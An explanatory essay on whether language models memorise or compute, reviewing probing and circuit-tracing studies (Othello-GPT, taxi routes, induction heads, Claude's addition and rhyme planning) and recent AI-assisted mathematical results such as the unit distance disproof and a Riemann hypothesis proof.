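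A probe may find information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. The model's predictions switched to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach. This is the hardest result for a retrieval explanation, because no training game could have contained those positions.

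Researchers who analyzed Othello-GPT's internals in 2024 found that it works out the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite this analysis to support their view that such models rely on heuristics. When they trained models further to write out the full board, the result was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) nevertheless describes a two-step process in which the model updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

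Both descriptions can be true. The rules of Othello are about short lines of discs, so a correct method could well consist of many local checks. A collection of rules that covers nearly every position is very different from a shallow heuristic such as ignoring the carry. It differs from a single compact procedure in the rare positions that none of the rules fits, so those are the positions to check for errors.

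### A taxi model and its map

Predicting a legal next move can be a weak test of whether a model knows the state of a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high, where a move is legal unless its column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

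Their main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random wandering. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of the test pairs of starts and destinations, none of which occurred in training.

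The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. With 10% of turns replaced, only 8% of that model's routes were still valid, down from 99%. The model trained on random routes did well at this level, but its share of valid routes fell to 74% when three quarters of the turns were replaced. It also often failed to allow the same continuations after two different routes to the same corner. When the researchers drew the map implied by its routes, some streets ran in directions that contradicted their labels. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

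Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the model trained on random routes and found a much better map than its routes suggest. They could read the taxi's position from the model's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the internal position to another intersection next to the destination, the model usually took the correct turn from there. They traced most of its illegal turns to interference. The model represents thousands of intersections in a small internal space, and it can confuse one with another when a long route is still far from its destination, a situation that is rare in training. Reinforcing the correct internal position raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

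So this model had learned a good map but sometimes lost track of its position on it. In the model trained on shortest routes, however, the same method could identify only 12.7% of intersections as reliably. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds up for that model, which had seemed best at navigating. The size and shape of a network also matter, since *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from using more layers.

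### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits also moves from the orbits to the force that explains them. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones were almost perfect.

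The researchers then trained the model further on examples of the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law when the researchers applied it to a simple model that had the true masses and positions.

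Kepler predicted orbits without using forces, so the model may have learned something coherent other than Newton's law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the original set-up had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the model had to learn which positions were close together, and it did so poorly. They trained new models on plain coordinates with random noise added. Models that saw 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly. The reverse was true of models that saw only the last two positions.

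This shows that the failure was not inherent in transformers, but the original model still failed. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws require only two. Because they only used probes, they showed that the force is represented in the network, but not that the network uses it.

### How many tasks does it take?

The taxi model learned a better map from random routes than from shortest routes, which suggests that variety in the training data matters. Raventós, Paul and colleagues measured the effect of variety in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023). In each of their tasks, a hidden set of eight weights turned eight input numbers into one output, with some noise. The model saw a series of inputs and outputs and had to predict the next output. The weights came from a fixed pool of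 tasks, whose size ranged from a few to about a million.

With a small pool, the model behaved as if it were identifying which of the stored tasks best matched the examples, and it did badly on tasks from outside the pool. When the pool grew to somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the model switched to something close to ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any weights, and could solve new tasks about as well as that method can.

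The behavior of the same kind of network, trained with the same objective, is thus consistent with retrieval on only one side of a threshold. The threshold applies only to this problem and varies with the set-up, so it doesn't show how many examples a chatbot needs.

### Step by step into unfamiliar territory

Zhao, Tan and colleagues were much more pessimistic in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters in two steps, writing out the intermediate result. One operation moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other shifted the letters' positions in the string. Accuracy was 100% on familiar combinations but close to zero on a combination left out of training, even when the model had practised both operations in other combinations. It also fell sharply when the strings were longer or shorter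 than in training. A little more training on the new cases fixed these failures. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had merely extended its range of familiar patterns.

Someone who understood both operations would not have failed this way, but training data often leave open what a model should do in unfamiliar cases. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. When given beginnings that break this order, such as "abaa", the models still made the numbers of a's and b's equal 43.7% of the time. By altering the training, the researchers produced models that did equally well on ordinary strings but much better or much worse on the broken ones. A high score on familiar cases therefore doesn't show how well a model will handle unfamiliar ones.

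Small models can show what training is able to produce, but they are weaker evidence of what a particular large model has learned. When a small model learns a general procedure, this proves that training on examples can produce one, while a failure proves that good performance on familiar cases doesn't guarantee a procedure. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained were tiny and had seen only a few operations on letters, so their failure is weak evidence about a frontier model. It would also be rash to infer from the work on modular addition that ChatGPT adds by trigonometry. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models have more numerous and larger circuits, which researchers have to look for in the large models themselves.

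### Multiplying longer numbers

Some researchers keep part of this control by further training an existing large model on examples they choose. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on unseen problems of the sizes it was trained on, but failed almost completely on larger ones. Adding written working to the training data did not fix this. The model's correct answers tended to involve pieces of calculation that were common in its training data. The researchers concluded that transformers match fragments of familiar calculations instead of learning the method.

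This is the strongest evidence for interpolation so far, since accuracy collapsed once the numbers had more digits than those in training. It shows less about what transformers can learn. Deng, Choi and Shieber reported in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) that GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. They first trained it with all the steps written out, then gradually removed them. A full table of such products would be far too big for the model to store. However, its training included nine-digit numbers, so the result does not explain the failure on longer numbers.

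### Invented facts

Researchers can also control what a large model has seen by inventing facts. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained models on statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models could not produce the composer's name, and they gave it no higher probability than a random name.

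A lookup table would behave this way if it had a row for the composer and none for the work. The result is good evidence that models can store individual facts much as a table does. But the models could reverse the statement when it was in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this difference in 2025 and found that it shrinks if the training data also include conclusions that a model draws from the facts while they are in its prompt.

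*Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, reports contrary evidence. They trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances between real cities and an unknown place called "City 50337". No training example identified the place, but the trained models could say that it was Paris and answer questions about its country and food. Models trained on input-output pairs from an unnamed function could sometimes write its definition. The models were unreliable, especially when the hidden fact was complicated, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues accept that models can infer facts this way and propose their own method as a test of whether such knowledge amounts to a robust world model.

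These two results can be reconciled. A model can learn one sentence about a composer in one direction without changing anything else it has stored. But linking "City 50337" to what the model has already learned about Paris makes the distances to many other cities easier to predict. If this explanation is right, a model should be more likely to infer an unstated fact when that fact helps predict many training examples.

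## What computations have been found inside large language models?

A complete table of two-digit sums and a program that adds by carrying give the same answers, so testing a model on those sums can't show which one it uses. Storage limits don't rule out the table either, because it would easily fit in a large model. To find out, researchers have to examine how the model gets from the question to the answer.

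### Decoding, attribution and intervention

Anyone with a copy of a model can read all of its internal numbers, but there are billions of them and none is labeled. One way to interpret them is decoding, which means using a probe to read a fact from them, as researchers did with Othello-GPT's board. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

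Attribution estimates how much each part of the input, or each component of the network, contributed to a particular output. This gives researchers a hypothesis about how the model produced that output.

Researchers can then test the hypothesis by intervention, changing something inside the network to see how the output changes. The simplest intervention is to switch a component off. A more precise one is activation patching. For example, a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". Researchers save the internal numbers from the France prompt, run the Germany prompt, and overwrite one component's numbers with the saved ones. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carries information that the model uses to choose the capital. Researchers repeat this for every component to identify a circuit.

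### Where the table ends

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers that process each token's numbers separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied tiny transformers without the second kind of layer, starting with no attention layers and adding one at a time.

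A model with no attention layers can use only the current token to predict the next one. At best, it approximates a bigram table, in which "Barack" makes "Obama" likely.

One attention layer adds skip patterns. The layer contains several attention heads, each of which can pick out an earlier token and let it influence the prediction. If "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in", a head can make "mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues could read these patterns from the model's parameters as tables with one entry for every pair of tokens, which is 2.5 billion entries per table for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

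But the head doesn't store each three-token pattern separately. For an earlier token a, a current token b and a next token c, the strength of the pattern is roughly a product:

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)

Here f₁ is how strongly "in" makes the head attend to "keep", and f₂ is how strongly "keep" favours "mind". A head that has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A table of counts would not make this mistake, so even a one-layer model differs from such a table.

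With two attention layers, a model can form an induction head, which continues a sequence that has started to repeat. Suppose the model has read the random words "lamp seven river cloud lamp":

1. At each position, a head in the first layer records which token came just before. The numbers for "seven" now include the information "comes after lamp".
2. At the second "lamp", a head in the second layer searches the earlier positions for "comes after lamp" and finds "seven".
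3. That head makes "seven" more likely as the next token.

After "seven", the same steps lead to "river". Elhage and colleagues confirmed that induction heads do this on sequences of completely random tokens. A random sequence of 20 tokens is almost certainly not in the corpus, so a lookup table would have no entry for it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) stress in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the rule works whatever the tokens are. It is therefore a rule with variables, like carrying. Induction heads do parrot text, but they copy it from the prompt rather than the corpus.

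Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers and found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When they changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. They suggest that looser versions of these heads, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most of what models learn from their prompts, though their evidence for large models was only correlational.

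A later study, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switched off all the induction heads in somewhat larger models. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted the next token in artificial sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

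A sceptic could fairly call the looser version a form of nearest match. But it searches the prompt, so it can't be how a model would find a similar question in its training corpus.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Single units inside a large model usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) address this by training a substitute for part of the model. Its units, called features, tend to respond to one recognisable thing each, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers trace which features contributed to an answer, then check this by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same team at Anthropic, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model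 from 2024.

Given "36+59=", Claude works along several paths at once, and these two matter most:

| Path | What it takes from the question | Middle step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | A stored fact: 6 and 9 give a final 5 | The sum ends in 5 |
| Rough size | One number is near 36, the other near 60 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |

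Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the closest one to 92 is 95. Claude doesn't need to carry a digit, and the answer will be right even if the rough path is off by almost 5.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing features. When they suppressed "ends in 6", Claude answered 98. The rough size was unchanged, but the last digit was now that of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the stored fact about 6 and 9, Claude's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. By analogy, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91, so the account is incomplete.

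The network needs the stored middle step because a single feature can't detect every pair of numbers with a given sum. Roughly speaking, a feature adds one contribution from each of the two numbers and switches on if the total is positive. A feature that detected every sum equal to 5 would have to switch on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so all four contributions together would be positive. But the same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals would be positive, and the feature would switch on for a wrong sum. The network therefore needs a layer of more specific features first, such as one for 6 and 9.

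Lindsey and colleagues call these lookup table features, but they cover only the 100 pairs of final digits, and Claude reuses them for all 10,000 sums. The addition method taught in schools also relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums, and nobody calls the whole method a lookup table for that reason. If Claude had stored "36 + 59 = 95" as a single fact, we would have no reason to expect suppressing one digit to change only the last digit of the answer.

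Claude also uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic, for example when it predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's numbering started in about 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. That citation could well be in the training corpus, but when the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998, so it had been adding rather than recalling the year.

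When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Claude had learned to explain addition from human explanations, and that skill is separate from the ability to add. Here the explanation looks more like parroting than the arithmetic does.

### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined arithmetic in four downloadable models, including Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Using prompts such as "226 – 68 =", they first patched components to see which ones affected the answer. The circuit they found in the smaller Llama model accounted for 96% of its performance on arithmetic. In the layers that produce the answer, only about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, mattered.

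Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important units to simple rules. One unit becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range a slightly more likely answer. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder when divided by a certain number. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

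To check that the rules produce the answers, they switched off all the units that followed a given rule. Accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by only 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, because other rules still pushed towards the right answer. They also tried switching off, for each problem, units that followed the rules that applied to it. In Pythia, switching off 25 of these units per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. Pythia's developers saved copies of the model throughout its training, and the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well already relied mainly on such rules. There was no sign that the model had done arithmetic some other way before then.

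This is the best evidence from inside a model for the sceptical view. Even a large collection of heuristics is not guaranteed to cover every case, and Llama did make mistakes that a correct algorithm would not. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to how developers design and train models.

"Heuristic" covers two different things here, though. Adding without carrying is a shallow heuristic because it gives wrong answers whenever there is a carry. The other kind of heuristic gives a true but partial fact about the result, and combining such facts until one number remains is a sound way to do arithmetic. For 226 − 68, one such fact is that the result lies between 150 and 180, which leaves 31 candidates. Another is that the result ends in 8, which reduces them to 158, 168 and 178. A second range that overlaps with the first could leave only 158.

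Llama's mistakes also fit this reading. Slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but together those rules pushed less strongly toward the correct answer. That looks more like a sound method carried out imprecisely than a set of shortcuts that point to wrong answers.

Both teams showed that the parts apply to any pair of numbers with the right properties, whether or not that pair was in the training corpus. Neither team searched the corpus for its problems, so the sums may not have been new to the models. Ameisen and colleagues add that the parts build on one another in a definite order, and they prefer to call the result a "graph of heuristics".

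Two papers suggest that these parts are quite general. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares arithmetic written in symbols, words and computer code in three Llama models. The units mostly followed the same rules in all three forms, though less consistently for division. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on how Llama 3.1 8B handles months, weekdays and times of day. The model uses one mechanism for all of them, so finding the month six months after August uses the same mechanism as 8 + 6. This mechanism represents numbers as positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 units, much as the small network that learned modular addition did.

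According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, we can therefore expect the model to handle unseen additions in various forms. That is reasonable for new pairs of familiar numbers, but it doesn't follow that the mechanism works for numbers of any length. A rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 15,000. If a model needs new rules for each range of sizes, its accuracy should collapse beyond the sizes in its training, as GPT-3's did when Dziri and colleagues gave it longer multiplications. Researchers would have to trace the circuit as the numbers get longer to see whether the same components handle every column of digits, which would mean the model has a general procedure.

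The type of mistake would also help show whether Claude adds by estimating or by carrying. If its rough estimate is too far off, the answer should be exactly ten too high or too low, even in sums without a carry. Someone who forgets to carry gets an answer that is ten too low, and only in sums that need a carry.

These circuits produce an answer in one step, without written working. Llama 3 also reads numbers up to 1,000 as single tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues note that this makes the school method harder to use. A model that reads one digit at a time might add differently.

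### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised that sentence or one like it, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas that became active before Claude answered "Austin". When they suppressed these and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". A memorised sentence about Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. When they instead suppressed the features for "capital", Claude named something other than a capital.

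Claude is still looking things up, since both steps retrieve a stored fact, but it uses the result of the first lookup to choose the second, which a table of ready-made answers doesn't do. Working in two steps can also take much less storage. For 1,000 cities and 20 questions about each city's state, a table of direct answers needs 20,000 entries. Two steps need only 2,000, with 1,000 entries linking cities to states and another 1,000 holding 20 facts about each of 50 states.

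The researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Claude was using a shortcut and a two-step inference at the same time, and the researchers found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined.

Models often lose only some of their accuracy on altered tests, perhaps because different mechanisms inside them compete. Millière and Buckner describe a study by Kim and colleagues of how language models handle syllogisms, such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". The models had a circuit that worked regardless of subject matter, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the network could override it when the conclusion was unbelievable. Such a model would do worse on premises that contradict common sense, as GPT-4 did, and still get most of the problems right.

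### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

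When they suppressed "rabbit" at that point, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The same changes had no effect at any other token. In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. In one of the successes they show, they added "rabbit" and Claude wrote a line about rain that ended with "a timid hare", so the feature seems to stand for the kind of animal and not only for the word.

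The planned word also influenced the words before it, including "like" in the line about the rabbit. Claude still produces one token at a time, but here its choice of a token depended on a word it had not yet written. An n-gram table can't do this because it uses only the preceding tokens. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

### How much of the model do these methods explain?

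Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. These examples show that Claude can chain two facts or plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

The method also involves studying a substitute for the model. In tests on a smaller model, using tokens that were fairly hard to predict, the substitute's top prediction matched the original's only half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections for all of the substitute's errors, but they can't interpret those corrections. On one prompt, a disguised request for malicious software, almost everything they traced led back to these corrections.

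A second gap is that the method takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, and doesn't explain why it attends to them. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The method traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attends to that token. An induction head is probably responsible.

Researchers also have to decide what each feature means, and they can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the feature for 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. They found the mistake because they could test every two-digit sum, but researchers can't test every possible input for a feature that responds to, say, harmful requests.

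*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises circuit research more widely, arguing that the standard approach assumes without saying so that one mechanism carries out each task. Researchers choose a set of examples to represent a task, such as addition, and look for the parts of the network that preserve the model's behaviour on that set. If the model adds small numbers one way and large numbers another, this approach can merge the two into a single circuit. Nikankin and colleagues also looked for their circuit using only problems that the model got right, so they could have missed parts that mattered only in its mistakes.

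A successful intervention is much stronger evidence than a failed search. When researchers change Claude's internal representation of Texas to California and it answers Sacramento, the result is hard to explain unless Claude uses the state to find the capital. But if researchers look for a procedure and don't find one, the model may still have it.

Each of these traces also explains only one token of output, while current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer a hard problem. Reading that reasoning is not a reliable substitute for tracing the computation. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong, and Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of a model's written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is correct.

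## Can memorisation explain results that nobody had published?

If a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, its training corpus can't have contained the answer, and we can conclude this even if the developer keeps the corpus secret. But it is hard to be sure that nobody had solved the problem.

### Ten problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025, Mark Sellke of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems that the site listed as open. The model had found papers that contained the solutions. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then wrongly posted that it had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Bloom pointed out that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't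 know of a solution, according to the news site The Decoder, and Weil deleted his post.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. That is correct about where these ten solutions came from. But Sellke and a colleague had asked the model to look for lost solutions, so its success tells us little about what it can do when there is no existing solution to find.

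Whether a proof is right and whether it is new are separate questions. To check that a proof is right, specialists read it or run it through a program such as Lean, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small piece of code called the kernel does the checking. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Lean would also accept a correct proof from 1950, so specialists have to search the literature to find out whether a proof is new. This is easiest for famous problems, since many people would have noticed an earlier solution.

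### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by using a longer distance that occurs in many directions on the grid. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into one unit. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no way of arranging the points could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

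In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ stays fixed as n grows. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or attached it to a program that searches through proof strategies. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematics in one shot and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help improve the write-up. One of the nine, Will Sawin, later showed that δ can be 0.014.

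Mathematicians can treat the points of Erdős's grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. They classify more complicated number systems of this kind by their degree. The natural way to generalise the grid is to take more and more points from one of these systems. Sawin explains that this gives Erdős's old bound again, so someone who tried it would see no reason to continue. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and let the degree of the number system grow without limit. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample using systems of bounded degree. He had considered increasing the degree but found the idea "very scary".

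This result counts against four of the five retrieval explanations. Neither stored answers nor n-gram statistics can supply a proof that wasn't in the corpus. The nearest match was Erdős's grid, and its closest variants give the wrong answer. A shallow heuristic, such as trusting the experts, would have led the model to try to prove the conjecture, but Arul Shankar read its reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. Interpolation is harder to rule out, because mathematicians had already used infinite sequences of number systems to construct error-correcting codes and pack spheres, and someone could count those uses as similar.

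*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of agents, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that reached the same central construction without internet access. The agents couldn't look the construction up, but the model might have memorised it, so this was a second discovery only if Gemini's training data end before May 2026. Researchers could rule out memorisation in such cases by using a model trained only on text older than the result.

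### Three polynomials

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point (x, y, z) to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and another polynomial map can undo it.

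In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives it in full:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, xy is −3/2 at the second point, so f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map with Isabelle, a different proof checker from Lean. They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

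In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the discovery, what mathematicians had previously believed. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. We would expect this reply if the counterexample was not in Claude's training data, although the reversal curse shows that a model can store a fact that a particular question fails to bring out.

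There is little public evidence of how Claude found the map. Van den Essen, who has worked on the problem since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear to him how Claude did it, and then shows that elementary mathematics would have been enough. Gao reports in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) that David Speyer soon found a geometric explanation, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. Claude may have used that idea, or it may have tried a great many formulas. The result is excellent evidence against stored answers, but we can therefore learn less from it about the other explanations than from the unit distance proof.

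### 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, and people contributed little to most of these results beyond choosing the problems.

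About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (2026), a blog about computer-checked mathematics. The other 400 or so did not. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

It is also harder to check that hundreds of solutions are new than to check the solution to one famous problem, and the episode with GPT-5 is a reason to expect that a few of these had already been published. But memorisation could explain the whole release only if nearly all of the solutions had been published before.

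On the same day, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, with a 199-page explanation written by AI. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*) that he would never have expected to see it proved in his lifetime, and that the proof used many things "that people had toyed with" but had not managed to put together.

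### The Riemann hypothesis

Primes become rarer among larger numbers, making up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only 7.8% of those up to a million. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and the actual count is 78,498. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about where a function called the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the formula's error for primes up to X never grows much faster than √X.

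Claude's first reported attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked a research version of the model for a proof in August 2026. The model only raised the proven minimum share of zeros that lie where the hypothesis predicts, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alpöge then worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and released a complete proof in November.

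They built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement for polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Creating the repeats requires differentiation, which can't be applied to whole numbers.

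In a letter quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Alpöge writes that he chose to combine two ideas from a simplified problem and guided Claude to the matching situation for whole numbers. There, a chain of theta lifts (operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another) replaces the repeated zeros. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum of length X, and Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him from then on.

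The evidence for this division of labour is Alpöge's own account. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them may make no sense. In a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the two to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse.

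A computer can check the proof, which Alpöge released as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified it the next day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he also confirmed that the theorem stated in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. This matters because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a wrongly worded statement.

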